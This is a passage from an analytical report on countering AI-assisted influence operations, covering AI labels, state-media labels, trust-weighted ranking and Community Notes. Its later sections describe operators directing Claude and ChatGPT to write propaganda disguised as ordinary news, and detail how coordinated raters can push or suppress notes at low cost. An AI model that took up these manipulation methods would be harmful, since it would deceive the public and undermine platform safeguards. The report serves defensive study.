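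Companies could fix most of this by agreeing on a format. TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026). So far, membership has not guaranteed that a company will use C2PA records. Meta also sits on the committee, but in March it was not attaching them to its own AI tool's output.

The audit covered the easy case, in which a large company's tool marks the file and the person who posts it leaves the mark in place. An influence operator has no reason to use such a tool or to keep the mark. Even a platform that scored perfectly on this test would label honest users' AI pictures and miss those from a careful campaign.

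### Whether AI labels change belief

Experiments suggest that labelling content as AI-generated makes people somewhat more suspicious of it. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, showed headlines to 4,976 American and British participants. Participants rated headlines with an AI label as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. The effect was about a third as large as the effect of a "false" label. Participants seemed to assume that an AI had written the labelled headlines entirely, with no human supervision.

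Gallegos and colleagues (2025) got a different result with longer arguments in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. They gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some that an AI had written it, told some that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved opinion by almost 10 percentage points on average. Nearly everyone believed the label they saw, but the labels did not significantly change how far people changed their minds, how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they meant to share it.

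The two results are compatible because people use the label as a clue when they see only a headline, but judge the argument itself when they can read all of it. A label might therefore reduce clicks on an influence campaign's invented headline but do little once someone is reading the article. Both studies were surveys, so neither measured what people do in a feed.

Some platforms go beyond labelling AI content and reduce its reach. Compare the Cloud's *Seven Major Platforms Have Independently Moved to Demote AI-Generated Content* describes this as a general trend, though TikTok, Meta and Google mainly require disclosure and Reddit leaves the matter to its communities. Pinterest lets users choose to see less AI content, according to PYMNTS's *Social Media Overhaul Platforms to Separate AI Content*.

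Demoting AI content may make feeds more pleasant, but it is a poorly targeted defence against manipulation, because honest users also write with AI and a campaign can still hire people. It would also have missed the ordinary users who retweeted Russian posts in 2016.

### Labels and limits on state media

State broadcasters are a better target for source-based rules because a platform can identify them without an investigation and they have real audiences. In August 2020, Twitter began labeling state-affiliated media accounts and stopped recommending their posts.

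*The Effects of Flagging Propaganda Sources on News Sharing* (Liang, Zhu and Li, 2022) compared 49,126 tweets from 30 Chinese media accounts before and after Twitter labelled the accounts. People shared the accounts' tweets less as soon as the labels appeared, and the reduction lasted, especially for political content. Twitter introduced the labels and the limit on recommendations together, so the labels may have discouraged sharing, or fewer people may have seen the tweets. The study therefore can't tell a platform which of the two measures to choose.

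Nassetta and Gross (2020) tested state media labels on their own in *State media warning labels can counteract the effects of foreign misinformation*. The labels reduced the effect of misleading election material from the Russian channel RT, but only when they were prominent enough for people to notice.

Twitter reversed both measures in the spring of 2023. It had just put a "state-affiliated" label on the American broadcaster NPR, which is editorially independent, and NPR stopped posting in protest. Twitter then removed such labels from all accounts, and at about the same time stopped limiting recommendations of state media. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found that likes and reposts for the English-language accounts of Russian, Chinese and Iranian state media rose by 70% in the following 90 days. The comparison had no control group, and Twitter was changing its ranking system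 in other ways that year, so the reversal may not explain the whole increase. Some of the extra likes may also have been fake.

The NPR dispute shows that any rule that depends on a list of sources can be abused by whoever keeps the list. A platform owner with a grievance can add a critic to it. Published criteria, such as whether a government appoints the editors, would make such abuse harder, although a government broadcaster with real independence would still be a borderline case.

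These rules also miss covert campaigns, because an operator who pretends to be a Texan has no state-media label. Limits on state media help against covert campaigns mainly by keeping a state's own broadcasters from picking up invented material and giving it an audience.

### Where an account is based

In November 2025 X began showing on profiles the country or region where an account is based, when it joined and how often it has changed its username. Within a day, users found that popular accounts posting as American patriots appeared to be based elsewhere. One called MAGA Nation, with almost 400,000 followers, was listed as based in eastern Europe. Since X shares advertising revenue with popular accounts, many of these were probably run for money.

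The panel also contained errors. X withdrew one field, the country where an account was created, because it was unreliable for older accounts. Travel and VPNs, services that route a connection through another country, can make the other fields misleading. A false screenshot that placed the US Department of Homeland Security's account in Israel also circulated widely, and X's head of product had to deny it. Inaccurate data can do harm when the public is eager to use it, since an exile or a soldier posted abroad can look like an impostor.

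Country information is still useful, and it costs the platform little. It lowers the value of a persona whose appeal depends on nationality, and the platform doesn't have to remove the account. X used it as a label, so accounts falsely posing as American kept their place in the ranking. Using country in ranking would be harsher, and would make sense only for accounts that claim to be somewhere else. The platform would need to recognise those claims, which again starts to resemble detection.

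### Counting votes by trust

Provenance weighting changes the ranking itself. A conventional ranking system adds up a post's likes and shares and counts each of them once. A weighted one gives every account *i* a weight *w*(*i*) between 0 and 1 according to the trust it has earned, and ranks a post by the sum of the weights:

score = *w*(1) + *w*(2) + … + *w*(*n*)

If a new account has a weight of 0.01 and an established account has a weight of 1, then 1,000 new accounts add 10 to a post's score, the same as ten established accounts. The platform doesn't have to find out whether the new accounts are fake.

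This makes fake popularity a hundred times more expensive, but the starting price is extremely low. NATO's researchers paid a quarter of a cent per item, so at that rate the equivalent of 500 likes from established users would cost €125 instead of €1.25. That is still affordable for one important post, but a thousand posts would cost €125,000, which would put off most commercial operators.

Sellers would respond by offering older accounts. An operator cares about an account's price divided by its weight, which is the cost of one full vote. The prices and weights here are invented.

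| Account | Price | Weight | Cost of one full vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | $0.10 | 0.01 | $10 |
| One year old, little used | $2 | 0.5 | $4 |
| Several years old, with real followers | $50 | 1 | $50 |

An operator would buy the year-old accounts. If the platform cut their weight to 0.1, a full vote from them would cost $20, and new accounts would become the cheapest option again at $10. The cheapest option determines what an operator must pay per full vote, so a platform should base weights on what accounts sell for. Age alone is a poor basis for trust, because operators can stockpile accounts, as they would to get round a waiting period.

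### Trust that flows through links

Web search engines faced the same problem two decades ago. Google's original PageRank method treated a link to a page as a vote for it, so spammers built "link farms", thousands of pages that linked to one another. *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004) proposed that people check a small set of good sites by hand and that search engines then spread trust outwards from those sites along links. Fewer than 200 checked sites were enough to filter spam out of a significant part of the web.

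Applied to accounts, with "follows" in place of links, the rule is

*t*(*i*) = 0.15 × *s*(*i*) + 0.85 × Σ *t*(*j*)/*n*(*j*)

Here *t*(*i*) is the trust of account *i*, *s*(*i*) is the share of starting trust it gets if people have checked it, the sum covers every account *j* that follows *i*, and *n*(*j*) is how many accounts *j* follows. An account therefore passes on 85% of its trust, a conventional choice, divided equally among the accounts it follows.

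Suppose an account with a trust of 1 follows ten others, one of which belongs to a farm of fake accounts. Trust loses 15% each time it passes from one account to the next, so the farm receives 0.85/10 = 0.085. If the farm's accounts follow only each other, the trust keeps passing between them with the same loss, and the farm's total settles at 0.085/(1 − 0.85), or about 0.57. That total is the same whether the farm has ten accounts or a million, so the operator gains no trust from the volume that AI has made nearly free. The operator can get more trust only by persuading more real people to follow the farm's accounts.

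Fake accounts can score well in a ranking that passes trust along links, because real people follow strangers. The Iranian persona that posed as an American liberal in 2022 would have scored well because it joined a community whose members followed one another. Such a ranking also favours sources linked to the ones the checkers started with, so a platform that began with American newspapers would give a Congolese radio station almost no trust.

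Few platforms say how much weight they give different accounts. The ranking code that Twitter published in March 2023 included a user reputation score based on PageRank and a boost for paying subscribers. X has since changed its ranking, so the score may no longer matter. YouTube says it raises authoritative sources in news results. After the 2020 US election, Facebook temporarily gave more weight to its internal scores of publishers' quality, the *New York Times* reported. Reddit's communities often refuse posts from very new accounts or accounts with few votes, which amounts to giving them a weight of zero. None of these companies has published a test of how its weighting affects influence campaigns, so the case for weighting rests on arithmetic and on experience with web search.

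### What newcomers lose

The passer-by who films police beating a protester may have opened an account that day. If the platform gives posts from new accounts a tenth of the usual reach, the video in the earlier example starts with 3 viewers instead of 30, and reaches about 14 people under a two-hop cap instead of about 140. The same limit would always apply to a dissident who abandons an account every few months for safety.

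Guaranteeing each new account a small test audience, with the chance to earn more, is safer than guaranteeing one to each post. A machine-written post costs so little that a few viewers are enough to pay for it. Guaranteeing each post ten viewers would give the operator in the flooding example 2.5 million views for $4,000. If each viewer is worth one cent to the operator, an account that costs $0.30, plus a cent for a single post, pays for itself at 31 viewers. The platform can therefore promise a new account about 30 viewers in total before it has earned any trust. If accounts cost $5, it can promise about 500. More expensive accounts would therefore let a platform offer newcomers a larger audience, but only those who can afford an account.

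An operator can also gain undeserved trust without buying an account. Loth and colleagues found that people recognised truthful AI-written text as AI only 44.6% of the time, worse than guessing, and suggest that an operator could use such text to build credibility before introducing falsehoods. This tactic would also work on a weighting system, but the operator would have to publish accurate material for months first and would risk losing that credibility the first time someone caught a lie.

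### Real people with borrowed words

Verified citizens can be part of a campaign too. *Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026) describes "cyborg propaganda", in which an organiser sends an instruction through an app, an AI model writes a different post for each supporter in that person's style, and the supporters publish the posts from their own accounts. The paper reports that one such product, LogiVote, has clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal.

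An account run by a real person passes every account check. If 5,000 real supporters with a weight of 1 take part in an influence campaign, they count as much as 500,000 new accounts with a weight of 0.01. Stricter weighting makes a network of real supporters more valuable because it reduces competition from cheap fake accounts.

It is harder to say what is wrong with supporters posting under an app's direction. Parties have long handed out leaflets and slogans, and the supporters presumably agree with what they post. Kunst and colleagues argue that the deception lies in hiding the direction, since readers take the posts for independent opinions. They also take seriously the view that such tools let ordinary citizens pool their influence against richer interests. They mainly propose regulating the companies that run the apps like political action committees, the American bodies that must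 disclose their campaign funding. This would expose a commercial service operating openly, but a foreign state using a private chat group would presumably not register.

### Provenance as a way to raise costs

Schroeder and colleagues make the fullest argument for provenance as a defence against AI-run campaigns in their paper on AI swarms. They expect operators to adapt to each new detector, so they want defences that make manipulation more complicated and expensive, though they don't expect to prevent it. They consider stronger provenance among the most promising of these defences. Judging whether a speaker is authentic and independent also spares platforms from deciding what is true.

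One proposal combines passkeys (login keys stored on a device that are hard to steal by trickery), cryptographic proof of where an account or file came from, and reputation shared across several platforms. Verified people could post anonymously, and ranking would discount synthetic engagement.

Passkeys make existing accounts harder to steal, so they would raise the price of stolen accounts, which carry the most trust. They do little about new accounts, because a script can create a passkey as easily as a password. Sharing reputation scores between platforms would stop a banned operator from starting again on another platform. It would also shut out a dissident whom one platform had wrongly banned, and a government that could influence one company's scores would then influence every platform's.

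The paper itself raises the most serious objection. When AI posts flood a feed, ranking systems and readers may fall back on follower counts, badges and existing fame, which would shift attention towards celebrities, politicians and large brands. Schroeder and colleagues think this could weaken democracy or increase resilience, depending on how open and accountable the trusted institutions are. Weighting that favours famous accounts would also amplify a Spamouflage video if a foreign minister retweeted it.

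A blog post on pixelraider, *AI swarms and the myth of the online public square*, objects that the argument assumes online debate once reflected what people really believed. The paper explicitly rejects an idealised picture of the past, so the objection only partly applies. But it is a fair warning about the limits of weighting. Even if a platform removed every fake vote, the remaining score would still come from the people who post most and from whoever the platform had decided to trust, and they may all belong to one political side.

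## Ranking by agreement across opposed groups

Even when a platform weights accounts by trust, a big enough crowd on one side can push any post up the ranking. Bridging-based ranking rewards a post for approval from people who usually disagree with one another. More approval from the same side then adds almost nothing to the post's rank, whether it comes from bots, paid staff or sincere supporters posting what an app wrote for them.

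Buying likes on an ordinary feed brings a campaign more viewers, and at the price the NATO team paid, 2,000 likes cost €5. One-sided material can do well on such feeds even without fake likes. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which rewarding engagement and personalising the ranking together made audiences more polarised and their reading more extreme.

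A simple bridging rule would score a post by the lower of its approval rates in two opposed groups. If 90% of one group and 10% of the other approve, the post scores 10%, and raising the 90% to 100% doesn't change the score. To raise it, the operator of an influence campaign would have to persuade the other group or use accounts that pass as its members.

### How Community Notes scores a note

The best-studied bridging system is Community Notes on X, which began as a pilot called Birdwatch in January 2021. Volunteer contributors write short notes that add context to a post, usually with a link to a source, and other contributors rate the notes. X says it will display a note if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it helpful. The system ranks only the notes, and the ordinary feed still ranks the posts.

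A "helpful" rating counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, set out the formula that predicts the rating contributor *u* will give note *n*:

predicted rating = μ + *i*_u + *i*_n + *f*_u · *f*_n

- μ is the average rating across all contributors and notes.
- *i*_u measures how generous this contributor usually is.
- *f*_u and *f*_n place the contributor and the note on a single scale of viewpoint. Nobody tells the algorithm who is left-wing or right-wing. It infers the positions from past ratings, and in practice the scale usually matches political orientation. If contributor and note are on the same side, the product is positive and the model expects a better rating.
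- *i*_n, the note's intercept, is the approval that is left once generosity and shared viewpoint have explained what they can.

The algorithm finds the values that best fit all the ratings, with a penalty for large values. The penalty is five times as large for intercepts as for the viewpoint terms, so the model attributes approval to shared viewpoint where possible.

According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), a note needs an intercept of at least 0.40 and an *f*_n between −0.5 and 0.5 to appear on a post. It also needs at least four "helpful" ratings from each side of the scale, and sometimes more. X repeats the calculation every hour and can withdraw a note for two weeks after it is written, after which its status is permanent. Since late 2025, a second model has also been able to approve notes with fewer ratings, so a note can now appear without meeting the 0.40 threshold.

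### Two notes with the same approval

The raters below are invented. Each has a viewpoint of +0.5 or −0.5 and a μ + *i*_u of 0.2. A "helpful" rating is therefore 0.8 above the model's prediction for an average note, and a "not helpful" rating is 0.2 below it. Laprevotte calculates that the penalty on the intercept has the effect of adding about nine raters who found the note no better than average. The penalty on *f*_n is a fifth as strong.

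| Note | Raters at +0.5 | Raters at −0.5 | Rated helpful | *i*_n | *f*_n | Displayed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 90 helpful | 10 not helpful | 90% | 0.30 | 0.93 | No |
| One-sided, ten times the ratings | 900 helpful | 100 not helpful | 90% | 0.30 | 0.99 | No |
| Mixed | 9 helpful, 1 not | 9 helpful, 1 not | 90% | 0.48 | 0 | Yes |

For the mixed note, the 18 helpful ratings add 14.4 and the two unhelpful ones subtract 0.4, for a total of 14. Dividing that by 29 (20 real raters plus nine imaginary ones) gives 0.48. The viewpoint term is zero because both sides rated the note alike.

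The one-sided note averages 0.8 on one side and −0.2 on the other. The model's intercept is the midpoint, 0.3, and the viewpoint term accounts for the gap. Ten times as many ratings in the same proportions would not move the midpoint, so an operator who controls only one side can't get the note past the threshold by adding ratings.

Because of the nine imaginary raters, a note also needs a minimum number of ratings. Ten unanimous ratings, split evenly between the sides, would give 0.42, and eight would give only 0.38. This fits the practical minimum of about ten that Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who run the programme at X, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*.

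### What a note does to a post

Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, tracked engagement with 40,078 posts with a proposed note from March to June 2023. They estimated the effect of displaying a note with a synthetic control, a blend of other posts that had been spreading in the same way. Reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. Miller and colleagues cite another study in which notes cut the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average and roughly doubled the odds that the author would delete the post.

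Yet *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (Chuai et al., 2023) found no such drop across the platform when Twitter expanded the feature, and suggests that notes arrive too late to affect posts at their most viral stage. Findings on individual posts also differ. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) cites research in which people gained followers and likes after their posts received a note.

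Notes may have a large effect on single posts but no detectable effect on the platform because they appear late and on few posts. Laprevotte cites findings that notes typically appear after about 80% of a post's engagement, and that 91% of posts with a proposed note never show one. If a note removes 46% of the last fifth of a post's reposts, the post's total falls by about 9%. If only 9% of those posts get a note, reposts across all of them fall by less than 1%, which would be very hard to detect. This calculation leaves out deletions and any authors who hold back because they expect a note.

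For covert campaigns, notes matter only when a post breaks out. A post that almost nobody sees will not attract ten raters.

### Why most notes never appear

By January 2025 contributors had written 1.85 million notes, of which 7.9% had "helpful" status, 4.0% had "not helpful" status and 88.1% still needed more ratings. The share needing more ratings has barely changed in three years, according to *Briefing*, an article by DiResta and two journalists at Indicator (2026).

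Many of these notes are waiting more for lack of raters than for lack of agreement. Laprevotte looked at 529,847 waiting notes that met every condition except the one on the intercept. A third of them would have passed if they had received more ratings like those they already had. Among the older notes in that third, 44% got no further ratings from established contributors after the first day.

Other notes fail because the two sides disagree, even about facts that anyone can check. After the Los Angeles mayoral primary in June 2026, posts falsely claimed that the conservative candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. One of these posts had 4.6 million views. Dozens of people wrote corrections, but none reached consensus, as DiResta (2026) describes in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*. Notes also did little during the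 British riots of summer 2024. VOX-Pol's *Crowd-Sourced Content Moderation* reports that the think tank Demos found them largely invisible to users.

### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers connect AI programs that propose notes. A new program can submit ten a day, and the limit rises to 500 if enough of its notes succeed. Contributors still rate the notes. Miller and colleagues report that the number of notes displayed each day, counting both human and AI notes, has grown by 86% since then.

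X's own program, the Community Writer, wrote 41% of the notes proposed in June 2026 and 52% of those that X displayed, while using 22% of the ratings. It was the first to propose a lasting note on 60% of the posts where it competed with another writer. It monitors early ratings and deletes notes that look likely to fail, which saves raters' time. On 42% of the posts with a displayed note, no person had proposed one.

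DiResta and her co-authors point out that X had not previously made clear that it operated these accounts. In September, six of the accounts wrote 55% of the notes that X displayed. About 9% of their notes succeeded, a rate no better than that of other leading AI writers, but X can draft notes on a scale that volunteers can't match. Twitter created the programme partly so that the company would not decide what counted as misleading, and X has now taken back part of that role. The bridging rule still prevents X from displaying a note that one side rejects, but it doesn't require X's software to draft a note on any particular post.

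DiResta also built her own AI note writer to check claims about American elections. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026), she reports that official websites often block automated visitors, and that an accurate, neutral note may still not get enough agreement on a partisan subject. AI can therefore produce more notes, but it doesn't add raters or make the two sides agree.

### Notes on Meta's platforms and TikTok

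Meta adopted the same method for Facebook, Instagram and Threads in the United States in 2025, when it dropped its fact-checkers there. According to figures cited by Laprevotte, it published 6% of proposed notes. *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks* (Mantzarlis, 2026) examines 6,519 published notes collected in the month before the 2026 midterms. About a quarter concerned American politics, and some of these corrected politicians, whom Meta's fact-checkers had not been allowed to check. Many of the notes offered opinions or unnecessary context.

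Meta's notes rarely cover what professional fact-checkers would have checked. Indicator's *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* reports that only 3.0% of a set of Instagram posts fact-checked by the news agency AFP's American bureau since April 2025 carried a note, compared with 20.5% for X's programme. Meta publishes only the previous day's successful notes, so outside researchers can't study the rejected ones as they do with X's data. In September 2026 Meta began tests in 16 Latin American countries, according to Engadget's *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried*.

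TikTok has a similar feature called Footnotes, and YouTube has piloted one. Selvam and colleagues know of no publicly disclosed bridging algorithms for fact-checking other than X's and Meta's, so TikTok's and YouTube's versions are hard to assess.

### Reranking the whole feed

Notes leave the post in place, but a platform could also use bridging to decide which posts people see. The largest test so far is *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), which recruited 9,386 adult social media users between July and October 2024 and assigned them to the platforms' normal ranking or to one of five alternatives.

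One alternative raised posts that scored well on Google's experimental "bridging attributes", which rate a text for qualities such as curiosity and respect. Another used the same scores minus a measure of negative qualities. A third, called Diverse Approval, replaced posts about political or social issues with "bridging" posts on such issues. Researchers designed four of the five alternatives to reduce polarisation and the fifth to add news.

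The experiment found a statistically significant fall in polarisation, and significant effects on users' positive experiences and the time they spent active. The study concludes that platforms can reduce polarisation without giving up engagement. An earlier experiment, summarised in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization*, moved posts that expressed partisan animosity or anti-democratic attitudes up or down in users' feeds. Moving them down reduced hostility towards the other party, and moving them up increased it. By contrast, removing reshares from people's Facebook feeds in 2020 had no detectable effect on their beliefs, so what replaces the removed material may matter as much as the removal.

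Nobody designed these rankers to stop covert campaigns. Those that score a post's text would probably be poor at it, because a language model can write a curious, respectful post as easily as an angry one. A rule that scores the reactions of real people on both sides is much harder to satisfy by rewording a post.

### What it takes to imitate both sides

An operator trying to push a note over X's threshold needs accounts that the algorithm places on opposite sides, and must first build a believable rating history for each one. Selvam and colleagues, four of whom work on Community Notes at X, simulated this kind of manipulation using real data. They found that fewer than ten coordinated ratings could push up to 10.7% of the notes with below-median scores over the threshold. So few ratings could not do this for any note that contributors had clearly rejected (an intercept below −0.05).

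They estimate that manipulating one note this way would cost about $30.50. Each rater must have a phone number from a trusted carrier, at about $3 a month, so ten accounts cost $30, and the ratings add about 50 cents. That is about $3 per rating, more than a thousand times the price of a bought like, but any serious campaign could afford it. Language models and automation could make the ratings almost free, but they don't make the phone numbers cheaper.

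X's defences against coordinated raters include looking for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes in the same way, so accounts reused on many notes are easier to find. X also recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. This also helps when raters are honest but some are much more active than others. *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) found that a small minority supplies a disproportionate share of the ratings.

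X's newest defence, deployed as part of the study, is to ask a random sample of contributors to rate a note. If their score is much lower than the overall score, X does not display the note. An operator can't choose which accounts X invites. If X invites 1% of contributors, an operator needs about 100 accounts for every rating, and the cost per note rises from about $30 to about $3,000.

Hiding an accurate note is easier than promoting a bad one, because a note needs approval from both sides, and an operator only has to reduce it on one. If six more raters at −0.5 mark the mixed note in the table "not helpful", its intercept drops from 0.48 to 0.38, below the threshold, although 18 of the 26 raters still approve. When Laprevotte replayed real data, one established account could suppress 24.4% of the notes it targeted, while five accounts working together could promote only 4.0%. In simulations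 reported in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), a coordinated 5–20% of raters could suppress the helpful notes they targeted.

At least one group seems to have tried this. Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* describes five accounts that worked together during the 2024 British election. They marked as unhelpful 97% of the corrective notes on the posts they were protecting, and 84 posts from Conservative accounts lost notes at an unusually high rate. Nobody knows who ran the accounts, and some of their objections to the notes were correct.

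The proposed remedies for suppression have drawbacks. The simulation study suggests watching for a sudden fall in published notes from one side, but the algorithm often misplaces notes on the scale, so the platform would need some outside check on which side a note belongs to. Laprevotte proposes displaying a note when the evidence from its raters is stronger, on eight measures, than the evidence for at least five notes that X has already displayed. In a replay of 857,256 notes, this added 35,945 notes, which randomly sampled raters found about as helpful as the notes that only X's rule displayed. Under the proposed rule, a single account could suppress only 5.6% of its targets, but five accounts could promote 17.7% of theirs, up from 4.0%.

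### Agreement is not truth

The Los Angeles case illustrates a more general objection. If one side has a stake in a false claim, a rule that requires both sides to agree will leave the claim uncorrected, and an influence campaign has good reason to choose such claims. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design*, examined 1.9 million notes and compared the ratings with data on political positions in 13 countries. As their title indicates, they attribute this problem to the design, so adding raters would not fix it.

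People on both sides can also agree on something false, or on something true that a hidden operator is promoting. Bridging measures reactions to a message and doesn't detect deception about who posted it. Opposition to data centres seems to cross party lines in the United States, so a bridging rule might well have ranked the Chinese campaign's posts about electricity bills higher if people had seen them.

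The harm to minorities comes from using a single scale. Suppose a misleading note about an ethnic minority receives 20 "helpful" ratings from the majority, ten from each political side, and four "not helpful" ratings from members of the minority, two from each side. Under the same assumptions as in the table, its intercept is 0.46 and X would display it, because left and right agree even though the majority and the minority do not. Meta's Oversight Board makes this point in *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, and adds that conflicts over religion, language or caste may not fit on one axis. It advises Meta to use extreme caution in countries with such conflicts, and to leave countries with a history of large disinformation networks out of the expansion until data show that its safeguards work.

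A model with more dimensions could represent more divisions, but Selvam and colleagues warn that it might bridge differences that don't matter, such as writing style or humour. It would also need more ratings per note, and most notes already have too few.

The risk to minorities would be greater if a platform ranked posts this way, because few people see a post that fails a bridging test on a feed, whereas readers can still see and reply to a post when a note on it fails. Many causes that later won wide support would have failed such a test at first. A platform could limit this damage by applying the test only when it recommends posts to people who don't follow the account, though new movements with few followers would still be at a disadvantage.

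## Campaigns that do not depend on going viral

Sharing limits, account weights and bridging scores act on posts in a feed. An operator can also reach people through a radio station, a byline in a real publication, a private chat, or the web pages that a chatbot reads. Most of these routes use an audience that somebody else has built. This solves the problem of distribution, which Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, described to NPR in 2024 as the operators' main challenge. OpenAI has now exposed 30 covert operations, and those that got material into real media outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

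### Broadcasters under state control

In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to supply an FM station, Radio Lengo Songo, with daily material that praised the government and Russia and attacked France. Anthropic cites the research group All Eyes on Wagner, which found that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary force, created and funded the station in 2017. The operator told Claude to work the talking points into ordinary news stories and to avoid formatting that looked machine-written. Telegram channels and local news outlets then carried the material. The operator also got material onto the national broadcaster in exchange for places on a Russian training programme for foreign journalists.

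The operator also used Claude to run the newsroom. Claude drafted contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, scored the staff's articles, and recommended whom to dismiss. Anthropic linked the operator to Politology, a successor to Wagner's influence branch, and rated the operation Category Four.

Anthropic also banned four accounts whose users wrote for Russian state media. One user, a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, turned Romanian and Moldovan news into Russian articles for Sputnik's Telegram channel and the news agency RIA Novosti. Other outlets repeated the stories, which made them look independently confirmed. The same user spread invented claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the parliamentary election of September 2025. An employee of a state-owned outlet wrote captions and voice-over scripts for live television, and at least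 one piece went on air.

Anthropic could not tell how much of these outlets' output came from Claude. One Telegram post that it matched to Claude's output had about 2,000 views. The outlets had audiences before they used AI, so AI probably increased each employee's output more than it increased readership.

A platform has little power over a station that broadcasts on FM. Banning the operator's Claude account took away a writing tool, but the station can keep going with human writers or another model. Denying the campaign its objective would mean telling listeners who owns and pays for the station. The national government is the obvious body to require that disclosure, but it benefits from the broadcasts. Platforms and foreign regulators can still label the station's online accounts, and other newsrooms can refuse to treat it as a local source.

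The evidence that such labels help comes from the social media studies of Chinese state outlets and RT, so we can infer little from it about listeners who have followed a station for years and may like its politics.

A label also disappears when somebody copies the story. The fake Malaysian news site that Anthropic exposed republished articles from Xinhua, Sputnik and other state outlets without crediting them. An editor who finds a claim in five places therefore needs to trace it to whoever published it first, because all five may have copied the same Sputnik story.

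### Invented journalists and front institutes

In October 2026 OpenAI published *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, about a Russian operation it named "Dark Clark" and an Iranian one it named "Bogus Bylines".

Dark Clark operated in Latin America through the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in the region. Its supposed leader, Mia Clark, did not exist, but its employees were real people. They did research and wrote much of what the centre published without knowing that they worked for Russians, as Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The operators mostly used ChatGPT for reports to an unnamed superior, some of which discussed pay, hiring and dismissals.

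The operators also made forgeries. During protests in Bolivia in May, they released a fake recording in which a state water company employee seemed to say that the government was about to declare an emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied this, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026). In Peru, the operators claimed to have emailed schools from an address that looked like the Lima education authority's, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose memory divides Ukrainians and Poles. Peruvian and Polish media ran matching stories, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament.

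OpenAI rated Dark Clark Category Five, the first operation it had placed that high. A politician's response to a forged email fits Nimmo's definition of that category, and getting that response required no followers. OpenAI also warned that the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so some of their apparent success may be exaggeration of the kind contractors give their clients.

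The operators of Bogus Bylines invented seven Western journalists. They used ChatGPT to polish articles about the US-Iran conflict and to write pitches to editors. OpenAI found almost 100 of their articles, dated between July 2025 and October 2026, in about a dozen outlets. One outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, but the articles often drew few comments or reactions.

The same people also wrote batches of social media comments, which hardly anyone answered. OpenAI rated the articles Category Four and the comments Category Two. This is close to a controlled comparison, because the operators, subject and AI model were the same and the main difference was that an editor had accepted the articles. But it only concerns access to an audience, since nobody knows how many people read the articles or what they made of them.

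An institute can lend the same kind of credibility. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) covers the International Burke Institute, which claimed to be an expert community based in Israel. Its website ranked countries on a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia. OpenAI found that 34 of the 36 articles it checked from the institute's experts were copies of work published elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name. People using ChatGPT from Russia promoted the site on five platforms. Typical posts got few views, though the operation's Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI put the campaign at the low end of Category Three and considered its infrastructure more significant than its audience. Some real people in Israel may also have represented the institute, but OpenAI could not determine their connection to the operators.

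### What an editor could check

Denial on this route depends on editors, conference organisers and universities, who decide whether to lend a stranger their audience. Simple checks would have exposed several of these fakes:

- One invented journalist, "Ervin B. Hoskins", described himself as an American freelance writer. Instagram's account information placed him in Iran, and X's showed that he connected through an app for West Asia, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). X introduced that panel only in November 2025, after the first articles had appeared.
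- The Burke Institute listed at least three current or former experts from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, and none of them had heard of it. UNICEF denied being a partner. The site named no founder or leader, as Brandt writes in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*.
- A call to the education authority in Lima would have settled who sent the email.

The Social Research Center would have passed most checks of this kind, because its staff were real and their research was original. Only the source of their salaries would have exposed it. Requiring research groups to disclose their funders would help if someone verified the disclosures, since a front group will otherwise name another front group.

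The cost model gives a rough idea of what editorial checks could achieve. Seven bylines produced about 100 articles, or about 14 each. Suppose a convincing persona costs $10, because it needs only a photo, a biography and a few social media accounts. That is 71 cents per article. If each reader is worth one cent to the operator, the persona breaks even at 71 readers per article. Now suppose editors insist on a video call and pay only into a bank account in the writer's name. The operator then has to hire someone, which raises the total cost to $1,000, and each article needs about 7,100 readers to break even. If editors also warn one another, so that a persona lasts for only one article, that article needs 100,000 readers.

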